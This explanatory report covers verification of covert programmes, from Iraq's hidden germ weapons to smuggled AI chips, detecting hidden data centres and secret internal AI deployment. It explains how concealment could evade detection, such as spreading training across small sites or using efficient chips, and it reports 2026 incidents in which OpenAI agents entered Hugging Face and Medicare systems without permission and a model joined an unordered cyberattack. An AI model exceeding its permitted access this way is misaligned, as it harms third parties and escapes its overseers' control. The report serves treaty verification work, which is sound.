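Iraq secretly destroyed its germ weapons in 1991, before United Nations inspectors arrived. But it kept its Al Hakam plant, which it passed off as a factory for pesticide and animal feed. The pesticide was a harmless relative of anthrax, and by making roughly 40 tonnes of it a year, the staff learned how to dry anthrax into a fine powder. Iraqi farmers disliked the product, but the disguise also helped the weapons programme, so not all of its cost was a secrecy tax. In 1995 the inspectors forced Iraq to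 admit that it had made biological weapons, and Al Hakam was destroyed the following year.

Iraq had now been caught after lying for four years, and it had destroyed its weapons without inspectors present. Outsiders had no good way to check its claim that the weapons were gone, and they had strong reasons to doubt it.

In 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq's biological programme was active, and larger and more advanced than before 1991. A British government dossier claimed, based on a single uncorroborated source, that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for weapons, found no credible evidence of such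 laboratories and no active biological programme.

Part of the reasoning behind this mistake was sound, because a history of successful concealment makes a failed search much less reassuring. Suppose an analyst gives odds of 4 to 1 that Iraq has weapons. If Iraq hid things clumsily, inspectors might miss real weapons three times in ten. A search that found nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and would lower the odds to 1.2 to 1. If Iraq hid things so well that inspectors would miss real weapons 95 times in 100, the same result would lower the odds only to 3.8 to 1.

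But a failed search should never make the analyst more confident that there are weapons. Honest inspectors always find nothing when there are no weapons, so a failed search can't be more likely when weapons exist. Even against the skilled hider, 20 independent searches that found nothing would lower the odds that weapons exist from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. The 2002 estimate listed concealment among the features of Iraq's programme. Once analysts believe that, every empty building seems consistent with hidden weapons, and they may forget that an empty building is slightly more likely if there are no weapons.

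Iraq's evasive behaviour, which looked like stronger evidence, had another possible explanation. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, considered Iran his main enemy. In 1984 he had told his officers that threatening to bomb an enemy could achieve more than bombing him. He may well have wanted Iran to go on fearing weapons that he had already destroyed. If he would have been evasive with or without weapons, his evasiveness was weak evidence of whether he had them.

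The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories seemed well supported because it appeared in an intelligence estimate and then in Powell's speech. An American presidential commission later found that the claim came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, so repeating it had added no evidence.

Punishing a country over a false alarm like this also makes obeying less worthwhile. The threat of inspection had helped to get rid of Iraq's weapons, but the watchers couldn't see that it had worked.

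### Insiders and inspectors

Photographs did not settle any of these cases. Pasechnik did most to expose the Soviet programme, and Iraq's nuclear programme was exposed by its defeat in war. Inspectors with access to buildings and people got Iraq to make its 1995 admission, but the later suspicions were disproved only after the country was occupied. Insiders were more useful than sensors against the Soviet Union, but false claims from Curveball, who was also an insider, helped make the case for war in Iraq.

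Officials also need enough technical knowledge to understand an insider's report. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992. An American military scientist dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept it only when a veteran of America's own germ-weapons programme joined the interviews. Another Soviet weapons scientist, Serguei Popov, had been in America for eight years before intelligence officials questioned him. Someone who fled a covert AI project and described an unfamiliar training method could easily be disbelieved too.

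Site visits help show which insiders to believe. American agencies thought that Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, but visits to plants such as Stepnogorsk revealed enormous capacity. Visits also make sensors more useful. American photo analysts at first objected when inspectors in Iraq contradicted them, but their interpretations improved after the two groups studied the pictures together.

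### How much of this applies to AI

The IAEA's best tool is a cloth wipe that picks up particles scattered by uranium enrichment. Baker knows of no similar trace that an AI project would leave behind.

Most of the equipment is also dual-use, with both permitted and forbidden uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. It places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites that need a great deal of power and cooling, but the same machines may serve a commercial product one week and a military programme the next. Covert AI development is therefore somewhat easier to detect than a covert biological programme, though a state could disguise a data centre the way Biopreparat disguised its plants, by doing real commercial work there.

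AI also changes faster. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Critics think the figure is too high, but the amount a bomb needs doesn't halve every year or two. The agency can therefore work out how often to inspect, usually every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. A limit on computing power has no such physical basis. Daley points out that better algorithms could let a developer stay under the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent. Daley adds that models can gain abilities from extra computing while in use, without a new training run.

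The main advantage for anyone trying to detect covert AI development is that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, far more so, Baker notes, than the supply of uranium or nuclear equipment. This matters because nobody can replace an advanced AI chip as easily as Iraq's biologists replaced imported growth media, the nutrients for growing bacteria. They had bought about 40 tonnes from a British company, using the Ministry of Health as cover. When imports became difficult in 1990, Iraq developed its own version from ingredients such as whey and cornstarch.

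Baker therefore suggests inspecting chips and building a mechanism into them, such as a tamper-evident record of what each chip has done. Declarations would help even if a government lied in them, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. But a built-in record is useful only if inspectors can find the chip, and a system that covers only registered chips would have the same gap that Iraq used. Baker argues that governments could start with an incomplete system and extend it later, as every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. However, the model text of the Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and a covert AI project might need much less time.

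Daley is less hopeful, because he thinks better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Data that prove compliance may also reveal how a laboratory works or how much computing power a country could mobilise. A government that fears spying will share less, which will leave its rival with more doubt, and opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculations.

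States may also have become less willing to accept any doubt. A second article from AMC Insights (2026) argues that verification needs some mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. New START, a later American-Russian treaty with an inspection system that Baker counts among the strongest, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Daley concludes that "We will not prove the negative", and that governments should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. This goal is more realistic but still demanding, because inspectors who discover a forbidden model after its builders have trained and copied it gain no time to act.

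An AI treaty could still make it easier for governments to show their innocence. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, because it had done so in secret. A government that gives up chips under a treaty could destroy them in front of inspectors who check the serial numbers. This would account only for the chips the government had declared, so the inspectors would still need an independent estimate of how many the country had.

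## Smuggled AI chips and hidden data centres

Outsiders have studied China's hidden stock of AI chips more closely than any other country's. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken large numbers there anyway. The buyers may be companies making ordinary products, so a smuggled chip doesn't prove that a covert project exists. But a government that wanted to build AI in secret could use the same supply, and estimates of the smuggling show how well outsiders can count hidden chips.

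### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the group's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Less than half of the estimate, about 282,000 H100e, comes from indictments and news reports about chips that were allegedly diverted or that auditors couldn't find. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that amount. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seemed to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported.

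To estimate total smuggling from these cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note in the same report gives 10 to 60. Epoch AI drew on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

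Most of the uncertainty comes from this guess about the share of smuggling that investigators found, which court files don't record. As a simplified calculation, suppose that half of the alleged chips reached China, which would be 141,000 H100e. If investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000. If they found a tenth, it would be 1.4 million, and if they found four fifths, 176,000. The full simulation, which adjusts the largest cases separately, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

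Epoch AI made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but a typical seller's sales are very uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The published figure is an average of the two simulations, with more weight on the first. As Epoch AI acknowledges, averaging narrows the range, since an overestimate in one simulation often offsets an underestimate in the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The errors may be related, because both methods rely heavily on journalists' accounts of the same trade and use some of the same cases.

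The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, within a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, but the two estimates are only partly independent, since Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure. Estimates that share a source can seem to confirm one another, as with the mobile laboratories in Iraq. CNAS also made one new check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although sellers may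 exaggerate.

Even the documented total may rise or fall. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but gave no number. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having the servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all the missing chips were found, the documented total would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. Epoch AI's simulation already allows for this possibility.

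The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, the firm believes that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power rating of over 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this into between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, assuming the rating covers only the chips themselves. If it also covers the surrounding servers and networks, the number would be roughly half that. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026. These uncertainties make it hard to tell whether the two groups disagree about smuggling or are measuring different things.

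Chinese developers can use more computing power than these figures indicate, because they can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal. An investment manager quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) describes chips that sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Rented chips would be a poor choice for a covert project, because the data centre's owner could notice unusual work or cut off access. But anyone counting only the chips inside China would miss them.

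### Why a secret project would be harder to count

Chip smuggling is probably easier to study than a covert AI project would be. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* notes that purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes are on public record. A state building a secret data centre would have no reason to leave such records, so a detection rate of 25 percent may be too optimistic for its chip purchases.

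Inspections have also been unreliable. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify where the machines are and to accept visits, but prosecutors say that defendants in the Super Micro case deceived inspectors about which machines they were seeing. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of helping the smugglers. GZERO Media reports that the companies often leave these checks to local sales staff, who benefit from sales. They therefore have little reason to look hard. Tsebelis recommended addressing this kind of weakness by changing the watcher's incentives rather than the penalties.

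The American agency responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year for enforcement, while the think tank CNAS estimates that smugglers earned about $140 million from just three reported cases. CNAS proposes a whistleblower reward modelled on a programme that gives informants on securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. It also wants chips to carry software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. This could reveal a missing chip without an on-site inspection, provided that the owner couldn't fake the proof.

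Smuggling makes the chips more expensive, but people still buy them. Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Part of that markup is a secrecy tax, which buyers pay to smugglers for the risk and effort of hiding the shipment.

### What a working data centre gives away

Once chips are running, they consume electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts (MW). Each chip also needs processors, memory and fans around it. Nvidia rates a complete server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 such servers:

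12,500 × 10.2 kW = 127,500 kW, or about 130 MW

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total closer to 150 MW, because they also count the switches that connect the servers.

A large order for AI servers can look suspicious because of the power they would need, even before anyone finds the data centre. In the Super Micro case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Grunewald calculates that these would have needed over 100 MW of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred MW in total. A supplier who compared the order with the country's capacity would have had good reason to ask where the servers were going.

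*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, is the most systematic attempt to work out which sites a watcher could find. It examines what would distinguish sites of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100e from ordinary buildings. It concludes that most sites of 10,000 H100e or more are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

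Their reasoning depends mainly on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 MW and needs large cooling towers or similar equipment, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with so much cooling looks unusual from above. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. A site with 100 H100e fits in a large shipping container and has no distinctive features.

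A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this account. His software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. But the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit of 10,000 H100e rests on a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

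Methods also differ in how much cooperation they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates those a country can use from outside, such as satellites, from those that need the suspect's permission. Here is how the main methods compare, combining Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with what the smuggling cases suggest about records and inspections:

| Method | Access needed | Which sites it can find |
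|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100e or more; few at 1,000; none at 100 |
| Aircraft | Permission to fly overhead | Much the same, since a sharper picture still shows only the outside |
| Grid data | Help from electricity companies | A useful cross-check at 10,000 H100e or more; weak at 1,000; none at 100 |
| Supply records | Help from chip makers and sellers | Chips in any quantity, but they lead to an owner rather than an address |
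| Informants | Somebody willing to talk | Any size, but fewer people know about a small site |
| Inspections | Permission to enter | Any size, once the inspectors have an address |

Grid data are less useful for finding smaller sites because of false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose a test of electricity records wrongly flags one innocent customer in 100. Among 1,000 large data centres, it would produce 10 false alarms, and inspectors could visit them all. But a site with 100 H100e uses no more power than a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those. The test would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million customers. Even for large sites, electricity records are only a starting point, because aluminium smelters, cryptocurrency mines and chemical plants also use a lot of power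 day and night. A site that generated its own electricity might not appear in the records at all.

Satellites and grid data are more useful together because they measure different things. If one has a 60 percent chance of finding a site, the other has a 50 percent chance, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 80 percent. But a careful hider would try to defeat both, and the failures would then not be independent.

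### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Monitors who can't find a hidden data centre may still be able to estimate its maximum size by subtracting the chips with known owners from the total made. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million, or 78 percent, have a traceable owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million are somewhere in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

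The bound is useful because it doesn't depend on how well anyone hides a building, but it is very loose. A million chips would be ten times as many as in the 130 MW example, and one hider is unlikely to hold them all. The figure of a million also rests on a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and the strict bound from the data is 4.5 million.

A traced chip may also not be where its owner says it is. Megaspeed was a known customer, and the dispute is about whether its chips stayed in its data centres. It isn't always clear from a company's name who controls it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. A government could also take chips from a company that had bought them openly. The bound therefore covers only undeclared chips, and a covert project could use others as well.

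It is also much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and located facilities holding just 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. A wider search would find more, but most of the world's advanced AI chips have a publicly known owner and no publicly confirmed location.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the hider actively conceals the site. They think a cluster near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide, but say the effects of active concealment need much more study.

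### What a hidden site could do

How worrying a site of 10,000 H100e is depends on what an agreement forbids. Most proposals set a limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. The draft treaty to postpone superintelligence sets it at 10²⁴, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, hidden sites would reach the different limits in roughly these times:

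| Size of site | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A site that satellites usually miss could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, whereas only a very large site, which satellites have a fair chance of finding, could break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a few years. The draft treaty would also have inspectors monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 1/600 the size of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. Inspectors would still have to search for chips that owners lied about, even if most owners declared theirs.

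A high limit is easier to enforce, but better algorithms would make it less safe over time, as Daley warned. Each time an agreement lowered its limit to keep up, more sites would fall into the range where detection is poor.

### Better chips and scattered training

The 10,000 H100e limit is effectively a limit on power, because satellites detect the cooling equipment rather than the chips. Epoch AI's conversions imply that a B200, a newer Nvidia chip that draws up to 1,000 watts, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Someone hiding a data centre could therefore replace 100,000 H100s with 40,000 B200s, cutting the chips' power draw from 70 MW to 40 MW. If the rest of the equipment shrank in proportion, the whole site would need about 75 MW instead of 130 MW. A 10 MW site could hold about 17,500 H100e instead of 10,000. Satellites would be just as good at finding buildings, but each site they missed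 could have more computing power.

Spreading the work over several sites would weaken the signal further. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then combine their results before the next step. They do this so often that they need very fast connections, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods exchange less information between chips, which lets distant sites train the same model. If 20 sites shared the 130 MW load equally, each would draw 6.5 MW, below the level at which Clymer's software worked.

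Koopmanschap and Barten list this kind of training among the trends that will make a fixed limit harder to enforce, but they don't estimate how quickly it will improve. For now, keeping it secret probably still means slower connections and extra staff. More sites also mean more chances of a mistake. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one was exposed. That discovery might then lead to the rest through shared suppliers or staff, just as catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments.

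### Would anyone build one under the sea?

Some people who worry about hidden data centres have suggested that they could be built on the seabed. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model there with 100,000 H100e. The Chinese company Highlander already runs underwater data centres commercially, and between 2018 and 2020 Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland. Fewer than one percent of Microsoft's servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Cold water solves the cooling problem, and submarine power cables already carry far more than 150 MW.

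Repairs are the main obstacle. Microsoft's servers contained no AI training chips, and when one server failed, the others took over its work. A large training run depends on thousands of connections that people have to clean, unplug and replace by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but Teague and colleagues expect this to be very expensive and cause long delays.

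An underwater data centre would be hard to find once it was running. Its heat would usually disperse before it warmed the surface enough for satellites to detect. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which often means inside the suspect's territorial waters, and the hum of the transformers would resemble that of wind farms, pumping stations and ships. But building the site would attract attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cable it would need. Few shipyards can make the capsules to hold the computers. Satellites can watch these ships and shipyards, and repair ships would have to keep returning to the site.

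Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building than at sea. Watchers with limited time should therefore probably concentrate on such sites, although the study recommends that intelligence agencies also monitor the sea.

### Watching from before the start

A hidden data centre on land is easiest to detect during construction, when observers can record the deliveries, the power connection and the workers. If an agreement began after the building was finished, observers would miss that period and see only the completed site.

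Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites could in principle be done once, at the start of an agreement. So few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could follow every new chip from production to a monitored building. If that worked, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would only have to find chips that already existed, which would gradually fail and fall behind newer ones. But past smuggling suggests that such tracking would have to improve a lot, and each year without it adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find. Investigators have also relied partly on luck so far. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese authorities discovered one alleged chip-smuggling operation during a drug investigation.

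Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its chips are doing. A reader of *Is a pause enforceable?*, an online summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, pointed out that some proposals would ban research on new models while allowing the use of existing ones. Large data centres would then keep running, and inspectors who had found them all would still need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

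## Secret AI work inside known companies

Satellites can photograph a large AI company's data centres, but the images can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running secret research. A company can also hide how capable its newest model is and what its staff use it for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders know little about how companies develop and use their most advanced models, particularly those kept inside the company.

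*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly available models if the company uses them for work such as AI research or training other models. The wider definition is more useful for monitoring, because a company can sell one version of a model and use a less restricted version itself.

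Internal deployment alone doesn't make a project covert, because companies need time to test a model before they release it and may have good reasons never to release it.

### Why a company might keep its best model secret

AI Futures Project predicts that a company with AGI would try to keep it secret while using it to automate the company's research. Its leaders would fear a public backlash and expect rivals to work harder if they found out. They might also worry that the government would shut them down. The leaders of America's wartime atomic bomb project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

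The company might still tell the White House. AI Futures Project argues that a president who knew about the project could help protect it, and would probably consider any employee who revealed it publicly a traitor. The project would then be hidden from Congress, the public and perhaps other governments.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that could do AI research, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a more mixed answer, such as that it would vary by company.

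The most common reason for keeping a model internal, raised in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. A shortage of computing power came up in ten interviews, and the danger that others would copy or misuse the model came up in six. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would be better off using its chips for research unless customers would pay ten times what the computing cost. The secrecy tax from lost sales could then be close to zero, because the company wouldn't have used those chips to serve customers.

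These interviews are better evidence of the reasons than of how many researchers hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and personal contacts. Participants also generally meant that companies would withhold a model from the public, which isn't the same as hiding it from the government.

An unreleased model is weak evidence of a covert project, because a company with nothing to hide might well keep a model internal too. It may lack the computing power to sell the model, for example, but it can still publish the test results. Fear of regulation or a public backlash, unlike scarce computing power, gives a company a reason to lie about what its model can do.

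### Money, customers and spies

The need for money is probably the main commercial obstacle to secrecy. It came up in ten of Field and colleagues' interviews. A startup founder said that AI companies must raise another $20 billion every year, which they do by showing investors growing revenue. But a company could keep its best model secret and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, or use the model to trade on financial markets. It could also show the model privately to a few investors, though each of them would be another person who could reveal it.

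A company might also need customers to train the model. AI Futures Project accepts that secrecy would be difficult if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with the public, but it expects that AGI built in the next few years could be trained without them.

Foreign spies might discover a secret project no matter what the company did to hide it. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project even though Congress didn't, and AI Futures Project expects the Chinese government to learn of an American AGI project in much the same way. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that Google rated the protection of its Gemini 2.5 model at the second of five security levels devised by RAND. Only the fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers.

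If spies do get in, a company that hides its work from a foreign rival bears the secrecy tax for little benefit. But spying is much less useful to anyone who wants the public to know, since an intelligence agency that discovers a secret model has good reason to protect its source. Foreign spying also doesn't help against a company that is mainly worried about its own government.

Companies can also expose their models by accident. AI Frontiers reports that an American government employee leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. A watcher can't rely on mistakes like this, but they are a risk of letting many people use a secret model.

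### How many people would have to know

Large AI projects have involved hundreds of people or more, as the contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini show. It's hard to believe that so many people would all keep a secret as important as AGI.

The usual reply is that AI would do most of the work. If a model can write code and run experiments, a small team could direct thousands of copies of it. Managers could record everything the copies did and erase their memories afterwards, which they can't do with human staff. AI Futures Project expects only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were safe. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used one of its research models. This shows that serious work on an advanced model no longer requires hundreds of users, though more employees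 may have known about the model than used it, and OpenAI may not have been trying to hide it.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the team matters. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one percent chance per year of revealing it, independently of everyone else. Over six months, the chance that at least one person does so is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know. With 1,000 people this is 99 percent, with 300 it is 78 percent, and with 30 it is only 14 percent.

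In the earlier inspection game example, a hider gave up if its chance of being found was at least one third. A company with 30 people who know about the project would therefore go ahead if leaks were the only danger. To deter it, a secrecy tax would have to take about two thirds of its gain. The one percent figure is invented, and people don't act independently, because colleagues may encourage each other to speak or to stay silent. A more alarming project might also give its staff a stronger reason to talk. But cutting the team from 1,000 people to 30 would probably matter more than these complications.

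People also have to believe a leak. Rumours of breakthroughs at AI companies are common, and many are exaggerated. Suppose such a rumour would appear in 60 percent of years with a secret breakthrough and in 30 percent of years without one. The likelihood ratio would be only 2, so hearing the rumour would double a watcher's odds of a secret breakthrough, for example from 1:20 to 1:10. Internal documents or records of the model's work would be much stronger evidence, but copying them is riskier for an employee.

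Secret work can still be exposed when AI replaces staff, because the AI may do things its owners never intended. In July 2026, outsiders learned of an unreleased OpenAI model because it had taken part in a cyberattack that nobody at the company had ordered. OpenAI (2026) said the model was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release.

### Known gaps between internal and public models

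Companies have often used models for months before the public could. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues also cite Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model finished in late 2022 but not made public until early 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 but held back a different model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. AI Frontiers reported that the unreleased model was still months from release.

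More recent gaps have varied. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it didn't plan a general release, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, but OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

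Mythos Preview is a good example of withholding a model without hiding it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for the model, including its large improvement in hacking. Anthropic also said the model had made its staff about four times as productive. However, the public had to guess at all of this before 7 April.

These cases only loosely fit AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months, since one gap was six weeks and another was more than a year. They also leave out any model that a company never mentioned, and some companies may soon have many of these. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is superintelligence, so everything it builds before then will probably stay internal.

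The number of months is also a poor measure of how far behind the public is. If some ability doubles every six months, a six-month gap puts the public behind by a factor of two. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same gap would put the public behind by a factor of 64. A company could therefore keep to its usual release schedule while its internal systems became far more capable than those outsiders had seen.

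### How long OpenAI took to find out what its agents had done

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' systems without permission. One incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the other involved a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The dates show how long a company can take to learn what its own AI has done, and how much longer outsiders may wait to find out.

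| | Medicare statistics site | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act | 18 June | 8 to 13 July |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | Mid-August | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | 10 September | About 21 July |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 23 September | 21 July |
| Time from first act to public knowledge | 97 days | 13 days |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from 11 July, when the attack was three days old and reaching its peak. For the Australian case, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of when it found the activity. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* also gives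 the dates of the breach and the notice.

Both delays happened at least partly because the activity went unnoticed. Forlini reports that the activity leading up to the Hugging Face attack began in May, and that OpenAI admitted it had missed early signals that could have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In Australia, nobody seems to have noticed the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to investigate why government systems had missed it. OpenAI found this earlier breach only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, much as catching one case of chip smuggling helped to expose an earlier one.

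OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the evidence, when the attack was already public. In the Australian case, OpenAI took more than three weeks to tell the government, and the news took more than five weeks to reach the public. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Companies probably disclose faster when outsiders already know that something is wrong, though two cases aren't enough to show this.

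These delays are only suggestive about covert projects, because OpenAI's managers weren't hiding the agents' work from its security staff. A company that built a secret model on purpose would try to stop the news from getting out at all. An outside watcher also lacks the records that OpenAI could search, so a covert project might take much longer to find.

But a secret project could also be easier to find. OpenAI wasn't looking carefully for this behaviour, and says it has since improved its monitoring. A secret project would also have human staff who might talk, whereas even the people running the tests didn't know about the agents' actions. The table is also biased because it can't include undiscovered incidents. If some agents' actions from June are still unknown, the typical delay is longer than these two cases suggest.

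### What companies now have to disclose

California, New York and the European Union have rules that touch on internal models. The table combines accounts from Delaney and colleagues and from Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

| Rules | Status | Reports on internal models | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | A published plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use; confidential summaries of those risks, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
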